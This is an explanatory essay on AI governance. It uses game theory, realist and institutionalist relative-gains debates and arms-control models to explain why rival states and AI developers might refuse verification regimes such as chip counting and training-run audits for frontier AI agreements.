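# Why rival AI states and companies refuse verification that would benefit them all

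## What verification is, and why refusing it is a puzzle

Verification is the part of an agreement that lets each party check whether the others are keeping it. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their missiles and used inspectors, satellites and instruments to confirm that the limits held, although neither government trusted the other much. Researchers have proposed similar arrangements for artificial intelligence (AI), in which rival governments or companies would hold back some of their work and let outsiders check that they had. Rivals often decline, even when each seems likely to gain more from the arrangement than from an unchecked race.

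A verification regime is an agreed set of checks (inspections, records, sensors, audits) by which parties confirm that the others are keeping an agreement. The individual checks can be simple. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) count any process or tool as a verification mechanism if it gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations.

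Most proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day and the work of building their successors. The literature often discusses two hypothetical successors. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most cognitive tasks about as well as people, and superintelligence would do nearly all of them far better. Both would need a great deal of compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) defines compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that an AI developer uses. Compute matters to inspectors because data centres are large, stay in one place and draw power, whereas a finished model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

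### What a check on AI could cover

The simplest checks concern chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras so that none leave unnoticed. A verifier could also estimate a chip's location from how quickly it responds to servers around the world. That would be less intrusive, but anyone who extracted the chip's private key could fake its location.

Checks on training runs go further, because they cover what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a data centre logs its chips' work and inspectors re-run parts of it in a facility that both sides trust. The chip-hours left unexplained must be too few for a forbidden run. Inspectors could also limit the flow of data between groups of chips, leaving enough to answer customers' questions but too little to train a large model across the groups.

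An agreement might instead depend on model tests. It is hard to show that the tested model is the one the developer really uses, and to run the test without either side stealing from the other. Safety practice is the vaguest thing to verify. A regime could require a safety case (a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable) and use interviews with staff and protected whistleblowers to find out whether the developer follows it.

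Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project that Gan uses as his test case, combines several of these. The United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. During a later pause, each country would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers would train models only in audited clusters.

Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the methods need years of research before they could work, though they think physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are more pessimistic about verifying anything beyond hardware. Nuclear inspectors could settle a dispute with a measurement. For example, when two missiles looked identical from outside and a treaty banned only one of them, inspectors told them apart by their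 neutron signatures. Nobody has a comparable instrument for finding out whether a model will do harm. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are often wrong. Counting chips is the closest equivalent to counting missiles, and an agreement that relied on judging models' behaviour would be much harder to verify.

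### The game of restraint and racing

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, gives a compact way to state why rivals might want an agreement and why they might break one. Suppose two parties, A and B, each choose either to restrain their AI work or to advance it. Gan uses four letters for the payoffs, and in each cell A's payoff comes first:

| | B restrains | B advances |
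|---|---|---|
| A restrains | C, C | S, T |
| A advances | T, S | R, R |

The order in which a party ranks the four outcomes decides which game it is playing. The numbers below are only illustrations.

| Payoff | Outcome for the party | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | It advances and the rival does not answer | 5 | 3 |
| C | Both restrain | 4 | 4 |
| R | Both race | 2 | 2 |
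| S | It waits while the rival advances | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by advancing, whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 5 by advancing and 4 by holding back. If B advances, A gets 2 by advancing and 0 by holding back. B reasons the same way, so both advance and get 2 each, although each would get 4 if both held back.

Lowering T from 5 to 3 produces the trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. A now prefers to restrain if B restrains (4 against 3) and still prefers to race if B races (2 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, meaning neither party gains by changing its choice alone. A's choice therefore depends on what it expects B to do.

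Suppose A thinks B will choose restraint with probability q. Restraint is then worth 4q to A, and advancing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q) = q + 2, so restraint is better when q is above two thirds. The general threshold is (R − S) / [(R − S) + (C − T)], so the more C exceeds T, the less confidence A needs in B.

### Which game a race to superintelligence would be

People who think an AI race is unavoidable usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the premises of the case for racing to argue that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. Those premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand this and care above all about survival. If so, a rival that sees the project under way has good reason to sabotage or attack it before it is finished. A system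 able to defeat great powers would also be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to keep control. Even a system that obeyed would give the few people directing it enormous power over their own country. These dangers push the payoff from racing alone (T) below the payoff from mutual restraint (C), so a state that is confident its rival will hold back prefers to hold back too.

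That conclusion depends on the confidence as well as the danger, as one of their examples shows. Suppose the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10 per cent. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds one, which it considers equally bad. It then races despite knowing the danger, because it sees holding back as the greater risk.

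Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, decline to pick one game in advance. In their model, written at the research organisation RAND, the first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of being first. A country that proceeds cautiously against a rival that accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c, which stands for misuse, war or loss of control. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when

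(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a coordination game, with the same two stable outcomes as the trust dilemma, when the inequality runs the other way. If accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, and being first is worth 10 units more than being second, the left side is 2. Any shared cost above 2 changes the game. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, reaches a compatible result in another RAND model, where adding cumulative existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

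The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a simple rule for how likely catastrophe must be before a side does better by holding back when its rival does. Let W be the value of winning with a controlled system, D the size of the loss if control fails, and p the chance that it fails. If the outcome is worth zero when nobody builds, a lone builder expects (1 − p)W − pD, so holding back is better once p exceeds W / (W + D). For a leader who thinks catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent, and for one who thinks it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

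A reader objected under the post that the prize might be as large as the loss, particularly for a leader who hopes superintelligence would save them from dying of old age. If W equals D, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, which few people in power would accept as a description of their own project. The writer Hunter Ash, whom *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes at length, starts from about that figure and argues that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons. A country can own a bomb without using it, but on the pessimists' own view, building a superintelligence and "firing" it are one act, so a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. This is a good point, but it lowers S without changing T. A very low S means that a party needs stronger assurance before it restrains itself, but it does not make advancing the best reply to a rival that really is restraining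 itself.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the trust dilemma as one of four possible situations. When loss of control looks terrible enough, each country pauses whatever the other does. When it looks mild compared with coming second, both race. The trust dilemma lies between these cases, as does a lopsided one in which the country ahead pauses and the country behind races to overtake it. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the countries are evenly matched, the winner takes all and there is little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas produce a trust dilemma when loss of control is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

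At the same 15 per cent, the forum post's rule puts the lower bound at 5.7. The difference comes mostly from what a pause is worth. In the post, a pause means that nobody builds superintelligence at all, while in Roussel and colleagues' model a country that pauses may still build it safely later. Modest changes in what the parties think they are agreeing to can therefore change which game they are in. So can the size of one country's lead, since the incentive to race is strongest when the countries are nearly level. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is currently limited, though growing.

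*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) again arrives at the prisoner's dilemma, this time by subtracting a multiple of the rival's capability from a country's own. In its model, domination by a rival is an immediate threat and losing control is a future one, so everyone cuts safety to gain speed. That may well describe how some leaders think, but all of these models take leaders' fears as inputs, and none measures what the leaders of the United States or China actually fear. The trust-dilemma argument shows that a race is avoidable if governments believe certain things, but it doesn't show that they believe them.

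### Why refuse the checks?

In a trust dilemma, verification ought to be easy to accept, because both parties want mutual restraint and need only enough evidence that the other is restraining itself. Katzke and Futerman note that checks remove the reason to cheat without changing the payoffs, because they make cheating visible and a party that cheats can expect the other to race in response. The checks can be far from perfect, since with the numbers above they need only raise each party's confidence above two thirds.

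Checks can deter cheating even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A gets T = 5 if it advances undetected while B holds back, C = 4 if both hold back, and R = 2 if B catches it in time and starts racing as well. A then gains nothing by cheating once the chance of a timely catch reaches one in three, since a one-third chance of 2 and a two-thirds chance of 5 average out at 4. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a related reply to critics who think the gains from cheating would make any AI agreement collapse. It argues that good checks make cheating less attractive because they make it harder for a cheat to build a large lead.

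So both parties prefer C to R, and workable checks would let them have C. Refusing the checks is puzzling because it looks like turning down 4 to keep 2.

Part of the answer is that C in the tables leaves out what each party loses through checking. An agreement is beneficial before that loss if C is greater than R for every party. It is beneficial after the loss only if C minus the loss is still greater than R for every party. In the example each party gains 2 from restraint, so checks that lose it 1 leave it better off than racing, and checks that lose it 3 leave it worse off. The loss includes both the money spent on inspections and the secrets inspectors may see while confirming compliance, a conflict that students of arms control call the transparency–security trade-off. Some parties may also lose more than others, and one party whose loss exceeds its gain is enough to prevent a deal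 that looks good for everyone.

Gan builds this limit into his model, where the gain C − R caps what a country will pay for monitoring. His illustrative payoffs are C = 2.5 and R = 1, a gain of 1.5. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating costs each country about 0.86, and both accept. If it cost twice as much, about 1.72, both would refuse, even though each still prefers restraint to racing and knows the checks would work. The numbers are invented and count only resources, not the harm from exposed secrets, but they show that a country can sensibly refuse a deal that would be good if checking were free. This probably explains many refusals that seem puzzling.

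Others depend on how a party measures a gain. Its absolute gain is what it gets from an agreement compared with having none. Its relative gain is what it gets compared with what its rival gets. If a deal is worth 2 to A and 4 to B, both gain absolutely, but A gains 2 less than B. In A's position, a government that cares only about absolute gains would sign, but one that subtracts some fraction of its rival's gain from its own may refuse. An analyst who counts only absolute gains will find that refusal baffling.

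It also matters what a party refuses, and how. A party may decline to talk at all, so others cannot tell whether it would have accepted any terms. It may accept limits but not inspection, for instance by promising to cap its training runs while keeping foreigners out of its data centres. Others then cannot tell whether it plans to cheat or plans to comply and has unrelated secrets to protect. Some parties set conditions that nobody can meet. A government might demand proof that its rival has no hidden data centre anywhere, or refuse to sign until tamper-proof chips are finished, when the technology is years away. Such a demand may be sincere, and one test is whether the government would accept physical inspections in the meantime. Finally, a party with a veto, control over procedure, or something the others cannot do without can block an agreement that the rest would have signed among themselves.

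## Relative gains: refusing a deal because the rival gains more

A government can refuse a deal that would benefit it because the deal would benefit its rival more. Inspections don't solve this problem. Even if they were free and never missed a violation, they would only make the government more certain that its rival was gaining more.

### The realists and their critics

The worry about relative gains belongs to realism, a school of international relations theory that starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can make them keep their promises. Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known modern version in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Under anarchy, states have to look after their own survival, so an insecure state considering a mutually beneficial deal asks who will benefit more, because a rival might use the larger share to build the means to attack it. Joseph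 Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that a state's basic goal in any relationship is to prevent others from improving their relative capabilities. He concluded that a state will refuse an arrangement, leave it or limit its commitment if its partners are gaining more, even when its own absolute gains are large.

Grieco was arguing against the institutionalists, above all Robert Keohane, who agreed that anarchy makes cooperation hard but gave a different reason. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argued that states cannot guarantee they will keep their promises because they cannot hand final control over their conduct to a higher authority. Two governments may therefore want the same bargain and fail to reach it because each fears that the other will cheat.

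Institutionalists think that information and repeated dealings can do much to fix this. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay for politics students, uses the standard example of a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players lose 1 each if both cooperate and 5 each if neither does. Over three rounds, each loses 15 if both always defect but only 3 if both always cooperate, so both have a reason to protect the relationship. The essay also quotes Keohane and Martin, who wrote in 1995 that institutions provide information, make agreements easier to reach and make commitments more credible.

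That is a good answer to the fear of being cheated, and it is more or less the standard case for verification. It is a weaker answer to Grieco, who argues that a state may fully expect its rival to comply and still mind what the rival gains by complying. The essay argues that a realist could convert the payoffs in the three-round game into relative ones. It also objects that the game assumes the later rounds will happen. If one side can eliminate the other, there may be no second round, and the players are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

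### Putting a weight on the rival's gain

Grieco wrote the concern as a formula. If V is a state's own payoff and W is its partner's, the state's utility is

U = V − k(W − V)

where k is its sensitivity to the gap. He thought k was always above zero, even between allies. A simpler version subtracts a fraction r of the rival's gain from one's own:

value = own gain − r × rival's gain

The two formulas agree when r = k / (1 + k). Multiplying out Grieco's formula gives (1 + k)V − kW. Dividing this by 1 + k, which is positive, gives V − [k / (1 + k)]W without changing which deals the state accepts. When k is 1, r is 1/2. As k grows without limit, r approaches 1, where the state cares only about the difference between the two gains. Two rivals with r = 1 can never make a deal they both like, because each counts the other's gain as an equal loss.

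To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a verified pause is worth 1 to the country that leads in AI and 3 to the one that follows, perhaps because the follower expected to lose the race. If each country subtracts r times the other's gain from its own, the leader values the pause at 1 − 3r and refuses it once r exceeds 1/3. The follower values it at 3 − r and accepts it at any r below 3. The follower may see the leader's refusal as bad faith, since the pause would make both countries safer.

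Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, noticed that Grieco's formula is more lenient than the doctrine it was supposed to express. Under the doctrine, a state refuses any deal that gives its partner more, so it must refuse Lieshout's example of a deal worth 25 to itself and 60 to its partner. The formula subtracts k times the gap from the state's own gain. With k at 0.7, the result is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. A small gap is also easy to tolerate unless k is very large. States can therefore care somewhat about relative gains and still cooperate a good deal, and realist pessimism is justified only when k is large or the deal is lopsided.

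Lieshout's other objection, that Grieco left out what happens if there is no deal, matters more for AI. A state that faces destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it, because the alternative is worse. So V and W must measure improvements over the world without the agreement, which may differ greatly from the present. If the follower would catch up anyway in an unchecked race, the leader cannot prevent that gain by refusing a pause, and so has less reason to worry about W than it seems.

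People can also disagree about who lost because they measure from different baselines. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* gives the example of the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which reaffirmed a status quo that China had largely imposed after 1962. Compared with the territory India wanted, the agreement was a loss for India, regardless of any goodwill that followed. A freeze on AI development would raise the same disagreement. Chinese officials would think the treaty locked in an American lead if they compared it with the parity they hoped for, but they might see it as a rescue if they compared it with a race they expected to lose.

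### What the weight does to mutual restraint

Concern for relative gains can also turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier trust dilemma, mutual restraint is worth C = 4, advancing alone T = 3, mutual racing R = 2 and being left behind S = 0. If each side subtracts r times its rival's payoff from its own, C becomes 4 − 4r because the rival also gets 4, while T stays at 3 because the rival gets 0. Advancing against a restrained rival becomes the better choice when 3 is greater than 4 − 4r, which happens when r exceeds 1/4. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma for values of r between 1/4 and 1.

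| r | T | C | R | S | Confidence in the rival needed before restraint is the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.8 | −0.3 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 3.2 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | No confidence is enough |

These numbers are again only illustrations, but the middle rows show how much assurance each side needs, which the cutoff does not. At r = 0.2 both sides still prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, yet each must be 92 per cent sure that the other will hold back before it does so itself. Checks that would satisfy a party indifferent to its rival's gains don't satisfy one that cares about them. Its negotiators will ask for more inspection, and they may be sincere.

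The general cutoff is (C − T) / (C − S), and beliefs about AI can raise or lower it. If the danger of losing control makes advancing alone worth only 2, the cutoff doubles to 1/2. If being left behind is a disaster worth −4, the cutoff falls to 1/8, because leaving the rival behind now brings a much larger relative gain. If someone believes both, the cutoff returns to 1/4.

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) reaches a compatible result in more general terms. Snidal agrees with the realists that pursuing relative gains impedes cooperation between two actors, and he thinks this gives the realists an important reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma. But he finds that relative gains matter much less if the original game, counted in absolute gains, is not a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, restraint in the trust dilemma remains stable until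 r is large enough to offset the difference between 4 and 3.

A prisoner's dilemma has no such margin, and any r above zero makes cheating more tempting. With the payoffs used earlier, a one-in-three chance of being caught in time was enough to deter cheating. With r = 1/2, honest restraint is worth 2 instead of 4, and getting caught is worth 1 instead of 2. Undetected cheating is still worth 5, because the victim gets nothing. Deterrence now requires a three-in-four chance of being caught in time.

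A moderate dislike of the rival's gains may do little harm if the AI race is a trust dilemma, as some analysts describe it, but it could make adequate verification unattainable if the race was already a prisoner's dilemma.

### More than two rivals

Snidal also finds that relative gains matter even less when more than two actors compete. Suppose two other competitors stay outside the pause that is worth 1 to the leader and 3 to the follower, and gain nothing from it. The leader then falls behind the follower but pulls ahead of the other two. Suppose also that each party compares itself with the average of its rivals. The leader's three rivals gain 3, 0 and 0, an average of 1, so the deal is worth 1 − r to the leader. It accepts at any r below 1, whereas with only one rival it refused once r passed 1/3.

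This works only because the outsiders gain nothing. If all three rivals gained 3, the average would be 3 and the leader would again refuse above 1/3. Agreements to hold back may be even harder for the leader to accept, because competitors who haven't signed can use the time to catch up. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines a treaty between the NATO countries and China that limits the compute used to train a model. In the scenario Finke considers representative for withdrawal, a country outside the treaty that was previously well behind acquires enough chips to roughly match the leading signatories. The United States and China might each accept the other's gains from such a treaty but still refuse it because of a third country's gains.

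The average is also a convenient assumption. A government that thinks mostly about one rival is close to the two-party case, however many other countries own data centres. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argues that the many-actor result depends on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions. His objection depends on whether states compare gains as absolute amounts or as percentages, which can give very different results. Suppose a leader has capabilities of 10 and a follower has 5, and a deal adds 1 to each. The gap is still 5, but the leader has gone from 2 times the follower's strength to about 1.8 times. A leader that cares about the ratio loses from an equal split and would need twice the follower's gain to keep the ratio unchanged.

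*The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) contains an exchange in which Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that let him avoid the realist arguments instead of confronting them. Snidal answered with a further proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disliked. The dispute may not matter much for the United States and China, because Snidal himself says that relative gains can affect the pattern of cooperation when a small number of states are the most important actors, and few states are at the frontier of AI.

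### When a rival's gain is dangerous

The discussion so far takes r as given, as if some governments simply disliked seeing others do well. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, instead traced the concern, and the disagreement between the two schools over it, to the constraints that states face, above all whether force is a usable option. Other theorists had traced the disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. If a rival could use today's larger gain to attack tomorrow, a state that cares only about its own welfare will act as though it minded the rival's gain. If fighting would be too damaging for the rival to attack, the same state will take the deal.

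*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains the idea by comparison with firms. Economists treat both a monopolist and a firm in a competitive market as maximising profit, and attribute their different behaviour to their different surroundings.

Powell's idea gives Grieco's k a meaning that can be debated. Suppose the rivals fight with probability p, and the state would then lose d for each unit by which its rival gained more. The expected loss is p × d for each unit of the gap, so k = p × d. If d is 5, the deal that gives the leader 1 and the follower 3 has a gap of 2, and the leader would lose 10 in a conflict. It should refuse if it thinks the chance of conflict is above 10 per cent. A leader with no ill will towards the follower would make the same calculation.

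On this account, the weight a state gives its rival's gain should vary between agreements. The United States could let China gain more from a joint project on medical AI, if nobody could use the results in a war, and object strongly to a smaller imbalance in military systems. A government that would accept a loss to hold its rival back, even where the rival could never use the gain against it, is acting from spite, which is a different motive. Powell's argument also implies that subtracting r times the rival's gain, as in the formulas above, counts the same danger twice if the payoffs of the race already include what a stronger rival might do with its strength.

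Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. In 1994 Powell argued that scholars had been mistaking effects for causes, because how much a state worries about relative gains depends on its security environment, for instance on whether attack is easier than defence. Saying that Washington refused a deal because it cares about relative gains therefore explains little unless one also says what Washington thought Beijing would do with the gain.

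Measuring r is harder. Researchers can offer people a choice between a deal that gives 2 to each country and one that gives their own country 3 and the rival 5. Choosing the first implies an r above 1/3, because 2 − 2r is then greater than 3 − 5r. But people could also choose it because they like equal shares, and individuals' social preferences sometimes soften their concern with relative gains. Officials also have to deal with intelligence reports and a finance ministry, which members of the public don't. The theoretical models don't include a measured r for any government, and r can't be inferred from a refusal alone, since the government might equally have refused because of the cost of inspections or to protect secrets.

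### How long an AI lead would last

If Powell is right, a rival's gain in AI is worth worrying about to the extent that it lasts and the rival can use it. Finke uses Emberson's (2026) estimate that US models are about 7 months ahead of Chinese ones. That estimate doesn't show whether the lead is permanent, or whether an army could do anything decisive with models that are 7 months better.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, note that AI innovations have spread rapidly across borders, which suggests that leads are short. But governments can slow the spread with export controls, limits on academic collaboration, or by nationalising important technologies. Whether a short lead matters depends on how much the next advance adds. Once two navies have a hundred ships each, one more makes little difference. In the race for the first nuclear weapon, by contrast,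 most of the advantage came from the final step of having a working weapon. Stafford and Trager think AI has some of both but is closer to the second case, because a system that could improve itself might quickly acquire abilities that are hard even to comprehend. They add that this is not guaranteed, since the returns to further improvement might fall steeply.

A government that expects AI leads to fade has little reason to fear its rival gaining more from a deal, because that advantage will fade too. But if it expects a seven-month lead to become lasting dominance, even a slight gain by the rival could look intolerable. The relative-gains argument about AI depends mostly on the prediction that a short lead will become lasting dominance, and there is little evidence for it.

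The leader may also refuse simply because the agreement would weaken its advantage. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement between the United States and China that is much weaker than a pause. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and let the other monitor it, and both could go on developing AI. Daley thinks this reciprocal warning is plausible if both countries expect development to continue, neither expects a small, temporary lead to become a long-lasting monopoly, and the harm from an emergency scramble to catch up would outweigh the benefit of secrecy. But if a large enough lead would be durable and decisive, the leader would have no incentive to join, because warning its rival would weaken that lead. The country that expects to fall behind would still welcome the agreement. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested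 partly on both sides' acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability, and that an AI race for a lasting monopoly may offer nothing comparable.

This leader could refuse without caring about relative gains at all. Suppose reciprocal warning is worth 1 to it, because there would be fewer false alarms, and a lasting monopoly would be worth 20. If warning gives the rival time to respond and lowers the leader's chance of a monopoly by 10 percentage points, the leader loses 2 in expected value and refuses even with r = 0. If the chance fell by only 4 points, the leader would lose 0.8 and accept. In the first case the deal doesn't benefit everyone, so the refusal isn't puzzling, although a follower could easily mistake it for a concern with relative gains.

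The value of 20 for the monopoly may be too high. A leader that doesn't count the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe, loss of control and an attack by the rival, will overvalue its lead and turn down warnings it should want.

The design of a limit also affects who gains. Finke points out that a cap on training compute would not stop AI from improving, because developers would still find better data and algorithms. Such a cap first constrains whoever has the most compute. If the American lead comes mainly from chips, the cap would remove much of that advantage, while Chinese developers could keep catching up by other means. If the lead comes mainly from ideas, it might largely survive. American and Chinese negotiators could therefore reasonably disagree about which side the same limit favours.

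### Rebalancing the deal

If the only obstacle is that the rival gains more, the parties can divide the gains differently. In the deal that gives the leader 1 and the follower 3, the follower could transfer 1 to the leader. Each would then gain 2, and the leader would accept at any r below 1. A smaller transfer may be enough, because it raises the leader's gain and also lowers its rival's. At r = 1/2, any transfer above 1/3 is enough. An equal split always satisfies both parties if gains can be transferred, the total gain is positive and both weights are below 1.

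Concern about relative gains should mostly lead to haggling over terms, such as market access or concessions in another dispute. If a party still refuses after its rival has offered to compensate it for the unequal gains, then either it cannot trust the rival to deliver the compensation, or nothing on offer can make up for what it would lose, or it had another reason from the start.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* takes a more pessimistic view of bargaining, treating any good important enough to fight over as a fixed sum, like a dollar, so that a better deal for one side is a worse deal for the other. That seems right for a share of territory, and perhaps for a share of the world's best chips. It is less convincing for a lower risk of losing control of superintelligence, which benefits both sides at once. In an AI agreement, the parties would bargain over both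 kinds of good, and they could adjust how they divide the first kind to make up for unequal gains from the second.

Unequal limits can do this without a payment. The treaty might allow the leader more compute than the follower, so that the follower gains 2 from the pause instead of 3. The leader would then refuse only above r = 1/2. This is wasteful, because the follower gives up something that nobody receives, but it is practical, because inspectors can count chips. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits, allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan abandoned the treaty in the 1930s. A follower may accept a lower limit while it is weak and resent it as it grows stronger.

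Stafford and Trager study a more surprising remedy, in which the leader shares some of its discoveries with the follower. They took the idea from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to pursue them and get help with civilian nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) plays an important part in providing that help.

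Their model has two states that accumulate AI knowledge one discovery at a time. In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. At some unknown point, a discovery leads to "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then receives a benefit in every later period, and the loser is harmed. Before that point, a discovery is worth α per period to the leader while only the leader has it, and α/2 to each state once both have it.

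Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader does not share the last step, which produces transformative AI. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both return to racing permanently.

Both states benefit from this arrangement. The leader is certain to finish first, and the laggard gains knowledge without paying for research. Accidents are also rarer, because only one state is experimenting and the laggard receives technology the leader has already tested. But the leader gives up exclusivity. If α is 0.9, a new discovery adds 0.45 to each side in every period when the leader shares an old one. When the leader doesn't share, the new discovery adds 0.9 to the leader and nothing to the laggard.

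A large lead can make the bargain easier, because a laggard with little chance of winning will settle for shared technology or drop out of the race. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect. But when each discovery is valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching, a very large lead can prevent the bargain, because the leader no longer fears losing and sees no reason to share. In one of their numerical examples, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race, a leader three or more ahead prefers not to share, and both cooperate only at a gap of two. They call this the Goldilocks effect. It requires high stakes, because a leader with more to lose will share technology to keep a more distant rival out of the race.

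This seems to conflict with another of Lieshout's arguments, that large differences in capabilities make states less sensitive to gaps in payoffs and so more willing to cooperate. Both may be true, because a leader that is far ahead has less to fear from its rival's gains but also less need for its rival's restraint.

Stafford and Trager's bargain also explains why a leader might fail to keep a laggard out of the race with cash, even though sharing knowledge works. If the leader pays a lump sum, the laggard can take it and race anyway. If the leader pays in instalments, it will stop once it is so far ahead that the laggard can no longer threaten to race, and a laggard that foresees this won't agree to the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

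The bargain doesn't require perfect verification. A leader probably can't hide a discovery once it profits from selling products based on it. A laggard that cheated on a large scale would have to hire people and acquire resources, which others would likely notice. Stafford and Trager suggest that the chance to cheat a little could even help by bringing in laggards that would otherwise stay out.

The model is incomplete as a plan for the United States and China. It measures the gap in discoveries, and nobody knows how many discoveries a 7-month lag represents. Stafford and Trager suggest that a real agreement could avoid this problem by requiring the leader to share all its research up to a certain date. Moving that date forward as time passes would keep the lag roughly constant. The model also assumes that transformative AI benefits whoever gets it first. It leaves out the risk that developers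 could lose control of the system, which is one of the main reasons for wanting a pause.

The nuclear precedent is encouraging but imperfect. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and only 9 have done so, and Stafford and Trager think civilian nuclear assistance helped persuade countries such as Egypt and Ukraine to go without them. They acknowledge that alliances also protected many of the countries that abstained, and that some scholars believe the assistance helped weapons technology spread. An AI laggard would also give up more than most of those countries did, because it would be agreeing to let its rival build transformative AI first. If that system gave the rival a decisive military advantage, no later bargain could restore the balance.

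## Inspection that exposes secrets along with compliance

An inspector who visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons also sees where the guards stand and how old the equipment is. A government may therefore refuse the visit even if it is willing to give up the weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control.

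Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states don't let each other inspect their weapons, a puzzle much like the one about AI. An arms race costs both sides money and leaves them with some balance of power. The two sides could instead negotiate a settlement that reflects the same balance and keep the money. Fear of secret cheating doesn't by itself explain why they don't, because a state can dispel that fear by letting its rival look.

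### The model step by step

Two states have a dispute, for example over territory. The arming state could build new weapons, and the monitoring state wants to prevent this. In each period the monitoring state either takes a costly action, such as an attack, sanctions or an arms build-up, or proposes how to divide what is in dispute. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the proposal. If it accepts, it then decides whether to spend an amount k on arming, which succeeds in that period with probability λ. Success becomes known at once, and the arming state can then demand a better settlement. The monitoring state detects a failed attempt with probability τ.

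Without a deal, one state arms. It keeps inspectors out because they might learn something that would help its rival in a conflict. It isn't trying to hide its intentions, since both sides know that it will arm.

Under a deal, the arming state gives up the new weapons in return for a more generous settlement. A closed deal relies on what the monitoring state can find out alone, through spies, satellites and intercepted messages. An open deal also relies on the arming state's cooperation, which might include inspectors, overflights or declarations.

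Either kind of deal has to deter cheating. Let S be the total value that the deal saves by avoiding arming and conflict. Let N be what the arming state would get once it had the weapons, P what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ the worth of next period's payoffs relative to this period's. A closed deal is possible when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat, meaning the expected benefit of arming minus its cost. The left side is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheating state loses it. A cheating state loses the reward if arming succeeds, because everyone then knows it cheated, or if arming fails and the monitoring state notices the attempt.

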